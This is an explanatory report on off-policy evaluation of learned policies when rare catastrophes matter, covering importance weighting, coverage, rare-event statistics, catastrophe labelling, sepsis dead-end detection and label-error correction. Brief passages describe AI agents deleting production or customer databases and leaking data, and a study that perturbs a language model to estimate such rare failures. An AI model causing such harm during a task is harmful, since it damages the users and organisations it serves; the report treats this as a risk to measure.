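# Off-policy evaluation of learned policies when some outcomes are catastrophic

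## Judging a policy from another policy's records

Off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods for estimating how well one policy, or way of making decisions, would perform, using only records made under a different policy. A hospital might want to know whether a computer-generated treatment rule would have saved more patients than its doctors did. A carmaker might want to know how a new driving program would have performed on the roads an older one drove. The methods were developed in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. They are most useful when trying the new policy could cause irreversible harm. The estimates are also hardest to trust in these cases, because the harm is usually rare and the records contain few examples of it.

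### Policies and the records they leave

A *state* is the situation the decision-maker faces at one moment, and an *action* is one of the options available in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A *trajectory*, or episode, is the sequence of states, actions and outcomes produced by running a policy once from start to finish. Designers usually attach a number, the *reward*, to each step. The *return* is the sum of a trajectory's rewards, often with later rewards weighted slightly less, and a policy's *value* is its average return.

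For example, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients in septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine to raise their blood pressure. The state was a set of 14 measurements, updated hourly. The action was to start vasopressin or not. Each hospital stay formed one trajectory of one-hour steps, lasting at most 120 hours. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

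The program in that study learned its rule from a log, without treating anyone. This is called offline reinforcement learning. In a common version, the algorithm uses the recorded steps to estimate what return tends to follow each action in each state, then shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. Because the return also depends on later decisions, the algorithm repeats the estimate, assuming the improved decisions from the next step on, and continues until the policy stops changing. Researchers hold back some of the records so that they can judge the finished policy on trajectories the algorithm did not learn from.

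A learned policy can differ greatly from the one that produced the records. In the hospitals outside the training data, clinicians gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, and the learned rule would have given it to 87%. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate what would have happened to those extra patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule would have earned a higher reward than the clinicians' decisions, and found the odds of death about a fifth lower where care had matched the rule. They also wrote that bedside use would first need randomised trials. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses this study as its worked example, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) agreed that off-policy evaluation is a fair way to generate hypotheses but cannot replace prospective testing.

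From here on, the *logging policy* is the one that made the recorded decisions, and the *learned policy* is the new one being evaluated. Many papers call the logging policy the behaviour policy and the learned policy the target or evaluation policy.

### Why trial and error is off the table

The obvious way to evaluate a policy is to run it and record the outcomes. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. But Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that in applications such as clinical trials and online education, the patients or students are part of the environment, and accurate simulators of people are hard to build. Without a simulator, the policy has to be run on real people, who bear the consequences of its early mistakes.

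Some mistakes are permanent. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can make up for any error later, which allows algorithms to try everything. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They illustrate the difficulty with a two-action problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner cannot know in advance which is which. The learner cannot ignore an untried action, because it may be the good one, but trying it risks permanently low reward.

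In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proposed letting the learner ask a mentor for help. They proved, however, that without further assumptions, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

A log offers another way to learn about risky actions, because somebody else has already taken some of the risks. It helps only with the risks that were taken. If the logging policy never took the action that leads to Hell, the log contains no evidence of where that action leads.

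### A running example

A small invented problem lets us compare methods against a known answer. An episode lasts 10 decisions unless a catastrophe ends it early. At each decision the policy chooses a cautious or a risky action. A risky action has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a cautious action never causes one. A catastrophe is the unacceptable outcome itself, a crash or a death, and a policy's *catastrophe probability* is the chance that an episode run by that policy ends in one. The logging policy chooses the risky action 5% of the time, and the learned policy chooses it 20% of the time.

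At each decision, the logging policy has a 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 chance of catastrophe. An episode is safe only if all ten decisions are safe, which happens with probability (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰ = 0.9950, so the probability of catastrophe in an episode is 0.50%. For the learned policy, the chance of catastrophe at each decision is 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002. The probability of a safe episode is then (1 − 0.002)¹⁰ = 0.9802, and the probability of catastrophe is 1.98%.

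| | Logging policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the risky action | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe at one decision | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| Chance that all ten decisions pass safely | 99.50% | 98.02% |
| Catastrophe probability | 0.50% | 1.98% |

The log contains 10,000 episodes run by the logging policy, with almost 100,000 decisions in total (a few episodes stop early). About 5,000 of those decisions are risky, and about 50 of the risky ones end in catastrophe. The evaluator has this log and knows how often each policy chooses each action, but doesn't know that a risky decision has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. Simply counting catastrophes in the log gives a rate of about 0.50% per episode, which is a good estimate for the logging policy but about a quarter of the correct figure for the learned policy.

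### The formal problem

The logging policy takes action a in state s with probability b(a | s), and the learned policy does so with probability π(a | s). For each trajectory τ, Y(τ) is 1 if the trajectory reaches a catastrophic state and 0 otherwise. The task is to use n trajectories that b produced to estimate the average of Y over the trajectories that π would produce.

Textbook statements of the problem, including Jiang and Xie's, define the target as the average return instead. The mathematics is the same, but Y counts only the catastrophe, while a return also includes other rewards, which can hide it. In the septic shock study, a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1, and Murray and colleagues warned that small rewards repeated every hour could outweigh the penalty for dying.

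The link between the two policies comes from writing out how likely a trajectory is. Its probability is the chance of the first state, multiplied at every step by the policy's probability of taking the recorded action and the environment's probability of moving to the next recorded state. Dividing the trajectory's probability under π by its probability under b cancels everything that belongs to the environment, since the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. What remains is the *importance weight*:

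w(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

The weight is above 1 for trajectories that the learned policy would produce more often than the logging policy did, and below 1 for those it would produce less often. Multiplying by it turns an average over one policy's trajectories into an average over the other's:

E_b[w · Y] = Σ P_b(τ) · [P_π(τ) / P_b(τ)] · Y(τ) = Σ P_π(τ) · Y(τ) = E_π[Y]

The sums run over all possible trajectories. P_b and P_π are a trajectory's probabilities under the two policies, and E_b and E_π are the corresponding averages. The evaluator does not need to know how the environment works.

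In the running example, each risky choice contributes a factor of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 and each cautious choice a factor of 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84. If an episode had only one decision, the logging policy would cause a catastrophe in 0.05% of episodes. Each of those episodes would have a weight of 4, and the product would be 0.20%, the learned policy's catastrophe rate. With ten decisions, an episode's weight is the product of its ten factors. An episode of ten cautious choices has a weight of about 0.18, and a safe episode with two risky choices and eight cautious ones has a weight of about 4.

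The middle step of the identity divides by P_b(τ), so it fails for any trajectory that the logging policy could never produce. The identity therefore requires *coverage*, which means that in every state, the logging policy must sometimes take each action that the learned policy might take. In symbols, b(a | s) > 0 wherever π(a | s) > 0. When coverage fails, the missing trajectories drop out of the sum. Because Y is never negative, this either leaves the expected estimate unchanged or lowers it, making the learned policy look safer than it is.

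*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists two requirements besides coverage, which it calls positivity. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one those actions would have produced under any policy that took them. Exchangeability means that, given the recorded history, nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcome; a violation is usually called confounding. The running example satisfies all three requirements by construction, but hospital records may not. Kalimouttou and colleagues, for instance, had no data on the source of infection or on when doctors brought it under control.

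### From radiation shields to reinforcement learning

Sampling from one distribution and reweighting to learn about another, which statisticians call importance sampling, is older than reinforcement learning. In *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, Andral (2022) found its classical formulation in a paper that Herman Kahn wrote in June 1949, when a group of American scientists were studying how thick shielding weakens neutrons and gamma rays.

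Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, introduced the technique to policy evaluation. Their goal was to let a program that follows one policy at a time learn about many in parallel from the same stream of experience, not to improve safety. They required a "soft" logging policy, one that gives every action some probability in every state, which is a stricter coverage condition than necessary. They tested their estimators on 100 randomly generated problems with two actions per choice and rewards between 0 and 1. Every episode therefore carried plenty of information about the policy's value, unlike in problems where a disaster happens once in hundreds of episodes.

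Researchers have since developed many other methods. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts them into four groups: reweighting, learned value functions, learned models of the environment, and "doubly robust" methods, which combine reweighting with a learned value function.

### What rarity does to the problem

Measuring rare outcomes takes many trials even when the evaluator can run the policy under study. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, shows that when an event has a small probability ε, an estimate from n independent trials has a typical relative error of about 1/√(nε). An error of 10% therefore takes about 100/ε trials, enough for about 100 occurrences of the event, however rare it is. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a robot failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000, at which 100 failures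 take about 280,000 runs. In the running example, measuring the learned policy directly to within 10% would take about 5,000 episodes and cause about 100 catastrophes.

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of rare outcomes, provided the analyst can choose what to sample. Owen simulates a software project of ten tasks to estimate how often it overruns 70 days. Plain simulation gave 2 overruns in 10,000 runs. Sampling longer durations for the four tasks that determine the finishing date made overruns common, and reweighting then put the true probability at about 3 in 100,000, so the plain estimate was about six times too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply the same principle to language models. They alter a model's parameters until a rare failure becomes common, then reweight to estimate how often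 the original model would fail. They argue that with more than a billion people potentially running AI agents, even a one-in-a-billion chance of deleting a production database or leaking sensitive data could produce many such failures.

Off-policy evaluation uses the same formula, but the evaluator cannot choose how the data are sampled and has to use whatever the logging policy recorded. People usually deploy a policy because they trust it to avoid catastrophes, so catastrophes are often underrepresented in the log. In the running example, they are four times rarer in the log than under the learned policy. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose the logging policy in advance so that later estimates are precise. For catastrophes, the informative choice would be to deliberately take more risky actions, which the evaluator was trying to avoid.

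The first of two difficulties is that the log contains few catastrophes. With about 50 of them, even the estimate of the logging policy's own catastrophe rate has a relative error of about 14%. If a risky action led to catastrophe once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, a log of the same size would more likely than not contain no catastrophes, and any weighting would then give an estimate of zero.

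The other is the weights themselves. The learned policy makes two or more risky choices in about 62% of its episodes and the logging policy in about 9%, so a small part of the log has to represent most of what the learned policy would do. The *effective sample size* expresses this as the number of equally weighted trajectories that would be as informative. Jiang and Xie call the general problem the "curse of horizon". If the ratio at a single decision can be as large as C, the weight of an episode with H decisions can reach Cᴴ, and the worst-case error grows with the square root of Cᴴ/n. In the running example, Cᴴ is 4¹⁰, or about a million, and n is 10,000, so the error bound is larger than 1, which is useless for a probability.

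Even an estimator that is correct on average can be wrong more often than not when the records seldom include an important outcome. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill compared a short-sighted policy with a much better one whose large rewards lay at the end of a chain of states that the logging policy seldom reached. With 1,000 recorded trajectories, importance sampling ranked the short-sighted policy higher around 60% of the time. It undervalued the better policy because the records often missed those rewards, and the same error makes a dangerous policy look safe when the records miss a rare catastrophe.

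## Defining the catastrophe and labelling it in the log

In the running example, the catastrophe is an event that anyone would recognise, and every occurrence is correctly labelled in the log. With real records, the evaluator has to decide what to measure and which events count as catastrophic, and then find those events among thousands of trajectories. These decisions can reverse the ranking of two policies before the evaluator has chosen an estimator.

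### What to measure

The most direct quantity is the probability of catastrophe, but it means little without a stated episode length, because risk accumulates. The learned policy in the running example causes a catastrophe in 2% of episodes of ten decisions, but would cause one in 86% of episodes of a thousand decisions. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) points out that over unlimited time, the chance of staying safe is typically zero from every starting point, so there is nothing to compare. For robots that run for a long time, it instead estimates how fast the chance of having stayed safe shrinks with each step. In the running example, that chance is multiplied by 0.998 at each decision under the learned policy and by 0.9995 under the logging policy.

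Expected cost allows for catastrophes of different severity. The evaluator assigns a cost to each harmful event, adds up the costs in each episode and averages over episodes. But the average doesn't distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. A policy that causes a harm with cost 1 in 20% of episodes has the same expected cost as one that causes a harm with cost 20 in 1%. An evaluator who cares mainly about large harms has to count them separately.

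Many studies instead subtract a penalty from the return whenever a catastrophe occurs, then compare policies by their mean return. Suppose that before any penalty, the mean return per episode is 10 under the logging policy and 12 under the learned policy.

| Penalty per catastrophe | Mean return, logging policy | Mean return, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 12.00 |
| 100 | 9.50 | 10.02 |
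| 135 | 9.33 | 9.32 |
| 500 | 7.51 | 2.09 |

The ranking flips at a penalty of about 135 because the learned policy causes about one extra catastrophe every 67 episodes and, before the penalty, earns about 135 more reward over those episodes. Choosing a penalty of 100 rather than 200 therefore means accepting the extra catastrophe in exchange for the extra reward. Readers who see only the mean returns may not realise that the penalty reflects this choice.

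Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out what published reward functions for self-driving cars imply about crashes. They compared three trips: one that arrives, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. If these earn 10, −90 and 0, for example, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0, the same as staying parked. The reward function therefore favours driving over parking whenever crashes are rarer than that. Of the nine reward functions they could analyse, seven gave a higher total to the trip that crashed than to the parked car. None of the nine required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world standards don't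 apply to it.)

Knox and colleagues accept that a large crash penalty can teach a beginner policy never to move, and suggest raising the penalty gradually as the policy improves. This is a problem for training, so an evaluator is free to use a different penalty from the designer's. The evaluator has good reason to do so, because all eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the trained policy satisfied them.

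Leaving the catastrophe out of a policy's objective is also risky. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to train two policies for dosing painkillers and sedatives. One policy was trained to minimise only pain, and the other to minimise both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Deaths were slightly more common among patients whose doctors had dosed more like the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.12) and less common among those whose doctors had dosed more like the joint policy (−0.32). Doctors may dose sicker patients differently, so these correlations don't establish how either policy would affect deaths.

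The joint policy's objective also reflects a judgement, because it weights death ten times as heavily as pain, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible pain for the whole stay. On that weighting, relieving everyone of that pain would justify up to 10 extra deaths per 100 patients. Romero-Hernández and Camara list the ratio among the model settings they tuned. It is usually clearer to report the catastrophe probability and the ordinary return separately, along with the penalty at which the ranking changes, so that readers can apply their own view of how bad a catastrophe is.

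### What a label is attached to

Even when the catastrophe is death, the label depends on how long patients are followed. In the septic shock study, Kalimouttou and colleagues counted deaths in hospital, whereas Romero-Hernández and Camara followed patients for 30 days after discharge. A treatment that postponed death until after discharge would look safe in a count of hospital deaths.

Labels can also apply to different parts of a record. A label on the *final outcome* records how the episode ended, such as in death or discharge. A label on the *whole trajectory* covers everything that happened along the way. If an AI agent completes its task after deleting a customer's database, the final outcome is a success but the trajectory is a catastrophe. A label on a *state* marks a situation that is itself unacceptable or from which an unacceptable outcome is unavoidable. Irpan and colleagues use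 a related division into "catastrophic" and "feasible" states. A label on a *state-action pair* marks an action that was dangerous in the state where the policy took it.

Importance weighting of whole trajectories needs only one label per trajectory, which is Y in the formal problem. Methods that evaluate individual decisions need information about which states or actions were dangerous, and logs seldom include it.

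A failed trajectory doesn't by itself show which decision caused the failure. Suppose, in a variant of the running example, that a risky choice has a 1% chance of damaging the brakes, and that the crash comes some unknown number of decisions later. If an episode has risky choices at the second and fifth decisions and a crash at the eighth, either choice could have caused it. Someone who didn't know the rules might also suspect the cautious choice just before the crash. Only a comparison across many episodes could show that crashes tend to follow risky choices, and the log has only about 50 crashes.

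In medicine, the patient's condition adds further noise. *medR* (2026), a study of reward design for intensive care, warns that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a severely ill one may die despite the best care. An algorithm that learns only from whether patients died can therefore attribute the outcome to the wrong treatments.

Records of AI agents are easier to read than medical ones, but finding the decisive step in them is still hard. An agent may take hundreds of steps and fail because of one early decision. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous, because finding that decision can take substantial expertise. *FALAT* (2026) presents an automated method that searches backwards through the dependencies between steps. It identified the exact step in 46% of failures on one set of trajectories and 29%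 on a harder, hand-crafted set, compared with 39% and 19% for the best language model used alone.

A simulator allows a more direct approach. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) took 51 failed attempts by a robot-control model, returned the simulated robot to chosen moments in each, and let it continue four times from each moment. It defined the "point of no return" as the earliest of these moments from which the success rate was at most 10% and remained so at every later one. With four continuations per moment, this means that none succeeded. The test is rough, because a robot with a 30% chance of recovering would still fail all four times in about a quarter of cases. But even this test is impossible with a log alone, because nobody can return a patient to an earlier moment and try a different drug.

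In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated how many more trajectories an algorithm needs to learn a good policy when the log has no step labels. If the aim is to maximise a sum of rewards, and the log gives only each trajectory's total, the number required grows by an extra factor of H, the number of decisions. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds, as when avoiding a catastrophe, the number can double with each added decision.

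The worst case resembles a combination lock whose log records only whether it opened, so nearly every attempt fails and reveals almost nothing. A log from a mostly safe policy instead contains too few failures. The result also concerns learning a policy, whereas an evaluator who needs only a weighted average of trajectory labels doesn't have to work out which step caused a failure.

### Medical dead-ends

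In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to infer dangerous states and treatments from final outcomes alone. They defined a *dead-end* as a state from which death is certain whatever treatments follow. A patient can enter a dead-end hours before dying. In this report's terms, a dead-end is a catastrophic state in the sense that the outcome is already unavoidable.

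They then set a limit, called the security condition, on how often a policy may choose a treatment that leads to such states. Let P_D(s, a) be the chance that treatment a in state s leads to a dead-end, and F_D(s, a) the chance that it leads to immediate death. For any probability λ,

P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ  implies  π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ.

For example, if a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or death, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

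The log contains neither of these probabilities, so Fatemi and colleagues estimate a related quantity with an artificial reward. A trajectory receives −1 if it reaches death and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Let Q_D(s, a) be the highest expected total reward any policy could achieve after giving treatment a in state s. Then −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. It equals 1 exactly when the treatment is certain to lead to death or a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy meets the security condition for every λ if π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a) in every state.

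They trained one neural network on this death reward and another on a recovery reward, which gives +1 when a patient leaves intensive care alive. Both networks' estimates contain errors, but a patient in a true dead-end has no chance of recovery, so the recovery network can be used to cross-check the death network.

The security condition is weak when catastrophes are rare. In the running example, a risky choice has a 1% chance of catastrophe, and cautious choices afterwards add no risk, so Q_D is −0.01. The condition then allows a policy to choose the risky action up to 99% of the time. A policy at that limit would cause a catastrophe in about 9.5% of episodes, almost five times as often as the learned policy. The condition screens out individual treatments that are likely to be fatal, but it doesn't limit the risk that builds up over many slightly dangerous choices.

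Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The treatments were 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The reported results are for a held-out fifth of the patients, including 282 who died. Fatemi and colleagues red-flagged states using thresholds of about 25% for the estimated risk of death and about 75% for the estimated chance of recovery, each taken as the median over treatments. These thresholds best separated survivors from non-survivors, but they are far from the certainty that the definition of a dead-end requires, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a red flag as a true dead-end.

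At the red-flag threshold, the method classified more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death as detrimental, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of non-survivors (about eight patients) as being on an unavoidable path to death up to 48 hours before they died. Red flags lasting more than eight hours were more common among patients who died (33%) than among survivors (0.5%).

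These results are good evidence that the networks can recognise patients who are likely to die, but weaker evidence that particular treatments made death unavoidable. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatments may have contributed to the fall, but doctors may have increased them because they saw patients getting worse.

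"Death" here means the last recorded point for a patient who did not survive, which can be when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. Some of these deaths may have followed from a decision to stop treatment, and other treatment might still have prevented them.

An evaluator shouldn't use the death network's output as the learned policy's catastrophe probability, because that output assumes the best possible later treatment, which the learned policy may not provide. Fatemi and colleagues also put extra examples of the final steps before death in every training batch. This helps a network recognise rare deaths but can push the estimated risk above the true risk.

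Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single estimate for each treatment with a distribution of possible results, and scored the treatment by the average over the worst part of that distribution. They also added a penalty that lowers the estimated value of treatments the records don't support. They tested the new method on the records of 6,188 patients with sepsis, of whom 836 died. It gave warning about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. Earlier warning is partly automatic, because the average of the worst results can't exceed the overall average. The new method also flagged survivors earlier.

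A better comparison is the chance that the method ranks a random non-survivor as higher risk than a random survivor. This rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Using only the distribution or only the penalty gave 0.77, so either change by itself produced most of the improvement.

It is not obvious why the distribution should help. If the only possible results are death and survival, the probability of death determines the whole distribution. With a 3% chance of death, 30% of the worst 10% of cases are deaths, and with a 10% chance, all of them are. Scoring by the worst 10% therefore multiplies the risk by ten, up to a maximum of 1, without adding information. The improvement presumably came from how well the networks learned. The comparison also does not test whether a flagged state was a true dead-end, because no record contains that label.

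### Certifying data with 200 labels

When step labels are unavailable, an evaluator may still be able to judge whole trajectories. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) describes a method for selecting a safe set of trajectories for a new policy to imitate. It needs only 200 yes-or-no answers about whether a trajectory exceeded its safety budget. First, a labeller compares short clips and indicates which is safer. A model learns from these comparisons and gives every trajectory a safety score. The 200 answers, on randomly chosen trajectories, then determine how low a score to accept.

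The test begins with the 15% of trajectories that have the highest scores, which would contain about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. It calculates the probability of finding as few unsafe labels as were observed if more than 25% of the group were unsafe. The group passes if this probability is at most 10%, which with 30 labelled trajectories means that at most four are unsafe. The method then lowers the threshold to test larger groups until one fails, and certifies the last group that passed. If the first group fails, the method certifies nothing and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

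Haroon and Fleming tested this on 15 simulated robot tasks. The imitating policy's average cost stayed within budget on 12 of them, but the method issued certificates on only four. On two of the three failures, even a policy that imitated only truly safe trajectories exceeded the budget, and the method correctly issued no certificate.

The guarantee limits the chance of issuing a wrong certificate to 10%. In repeated draws of the labels, the rate never exceeded 7.8%, but that rate counts refusals as correct. On one task, fewer than 1% of draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. Someone holding a certificate therefore also needs to know how often the method refuses.

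The certificate covers the training set, not the policy trained on it. On the remaining failed task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well within the tolerance, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming also bounded the risk of the policies themselves, but they had to run the policies to do so, which off-policy evaluation is meant to avoid.

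A tolerance of 25% is also far too loose for catastrophes. Only 0.5% of episodes in the running example's log contain catastrophes, so the log would meet that tolerance with no filtering. When Haroon and Fleming tightened the tolerance to 5%, the method certified nothing. This is unsurprising, since 30 safe trajectories out of 30 rule out only an unsafe share above about 7%. To certify a group at 0.5% with the same confidence, an evaluator would need about 460 labelled trajectories from it, all safe.

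### When the labels are wrong

Haroon and Fleming took their labels from the simulator's own cost function, so their main results involve no labelling mistakes. A hospital coder or a language model reading transcripts will mislabel some episodes. The labeller's *sensitivity* is the share of true catastrophes it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe episodes it leaves unflagged.

Suppose the log of 10,000 episodes contains 50 catastrophes, and a labeller has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

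| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |
| Total | about 140 | about 9,860 | 10,000 |

The labeller flags about 140 episodes, and 71% of them are safe. Counting flags gives a catastrophe rate of 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. There are 199 safe episodes for every catastrophe, so wrongly flagging 1% of the safe episodes produces about two false alarms for every catastrophe.

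These errors also distort the comparison between policies. If the labeller makes mistakes at the same rates on the learned policy's episodes, it will flag 2.6% of them, and the learned policy will look less than twice as dangerous as the logging policy rather than four times as dangerous. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels the false alarms, but the difference still shrinks, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows for a similar comparison in drug discovery. Here it falls from 1.48 percentage points to 1.17.

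Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it for language models that grade other models' answers. If p is the flagged share,

corrected rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.01395 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 0.005, the true rate. Subtracting 0.01 removes the expected false alarms, and dividing by 0.79 allows for the missed catastrophes.

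The correction works well only if the evaluator knows the specificity very precisely. If the true specificity is 99% but the evaluator believes it is 98.6%, the corrected rate falls slightly below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers and set negative results to zero. Doing the same with a catastrophe rate could be badly misleading.

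Lee and colleagues recommend estimating both error rates from a hand-labelled calibration set, and give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. In the running example, with 1,000 hand-checked safe episodes and 50 catastrophes, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.42 percentage points on an estimate of 0.50%. Nearly all of this error comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

When catastrophes are rare, it is often better to check the flagged episodes by hand. Reviewing all 140 removes the false alarms and leaves 40 confirmed catastrophes. It does not find the ten missed catastrophes among the 9,860 unflagged episodes, and a random check of 1,000 of those would find about one.

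*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the labeller is so poor that its sensitivity and specificity add up to only a little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the labeller flags nothing, its labels give the correction no information to use. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, an AI judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and on one dataset it flagged none.

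Labelling errors are harder to correct for in off-policy evaluation than in ordinary counting, because the episodes carry unequal weights. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction fails if the errors are related to the weights. Suppose the labeller wrongly flags 5% of safe episodes that contain two or more risky choices, but only 0.6% of other safe episodes. The false-alarm rate over the whole log is still about 1%, so an ordinary check would not reveal the problem. But episodes with two or more risky choices would make up 62% of the learned policy's episodes, compared with 9% of the log. After weighting, the false-alarm rate is about 3.3%, and a correction that assumes 1% puts the learned policy's catastrophe probability at 4.9% instead of 1.98%. An evaluator should therefore check the labeller separately on the episodes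 with large weights.

### When the log contains no failures

All of these methods depend on recorded examples of catastrophes. If no patient in the records had died, the death reward of Fatemi and colleagues would be zero everywhere, and so would Q_D. The security condition would then allow every treatment at any frequency. The cross-check against the recovery network would not reveal the problem, because every recorded patient recovered. Killian and colleagues' version would have no bad results to average. Haroon and Fleming's test would find no unsafe labels and certify the largest group it could test.

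Even a carefully collected log can contain almost no catastrophes. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, observe that expert demonstrations rarely show a robot close to an obstacle, so a robot learns little about collisions from them. Simply adding collision records to the training data did not help. Robots trained this way collided in 14.8% of simulated runs, against 12.3% for robots trained only on successes, a difference within the variation between runs. Collisions fell when Wang and colleagues used the collision records only to lower the estimated value of dangerous situations and had the robot imitate only successful runs.

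They could collect those records in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody. Jang and colleagues also trained their robot-arm system on failures, using 203 failed attempts at pouring almonds into a pan and 150 successful ones. They acknowledge that their method relies on such failures, and that without enough data it may fail to distinguish a safe region from an unexplored one.

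## Checking whether the log can answer the question

Once the catastrophes are labeled, the evaluator should check how much evidence the log contains about the learned policy before estimating anything, because most estimators will produce a number even when there is almost none. The evaluator should find out whether the logging policy ever took the actions the learned policy would take, how many catastrophes the log contains, and how many of those happened on paths the learned policy would follow. It also matters how much of the log still counts after weighting, and whether something unrecorded could have influenced both the actions and the outcomes. The evaluator can do most of these checks from the log, but the last also requires knowing how people made the decisions.

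### Coverage

In the running example, coverage is easy to confirm because the logging policy chooses the risky action 5% of the time in every state. In a real log, the evaluator has to count how often the logging policy took each action the learned policy would take in each kind of state. If the count is zero, the log contains no direct evidence about that action in that kind of state. If it is very small, a few episodes will receive very large weights.

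The check is most reliable when software made the decisions and recorded the probability of each one. In *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019) describe a Microsoft system that stored this probability with every action. They warn that the correct probability becomes much harder to recover if a later rule overrides the system's choice. Doctors don't record probabilities, so the evaluator has to estimate them. Small probabilities need the most care. If doctors choose a treatment 5% of the time and the evaluator's model estimates 2%, a weight of 4 becomes 10. Medical records contain many rare choices. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, cites a case in which some actions were up to 6,400 times as common as others.

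Learned policies can also favour actions with poor coverage. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that policies trained on sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records contained no comparable patients who went untreated, so the algorithm had data on the bad results of treatment but none on the results of withholding it. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a related problem, in which common treatments for very ill patients have reliably low estimated values, while rare treatments have noisy estimates that are sometimes high by chance. Good average coverage is therefore not enough if the gaps are in the states where the learned policy departs from past practice.

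### Counting the catastrophes

The relative error of an estimated catastrophe rate depends on how many catastrophes the log contains, not on how many episodes, as Owen's formula for rare events implies. If the log contains k catastrophes, the count has a standard deviation of about √k, so the relative error is about √k / k = 1/√k. This is about 50% for 4 catastrophes, 20% for 25 and 5% for 400.

Hatamyar and Kreif (2023) faced the same limit in *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes*, their study of health insurance and infant mortality in Indonesia, because most observations contribute little information when the outcome is rare.

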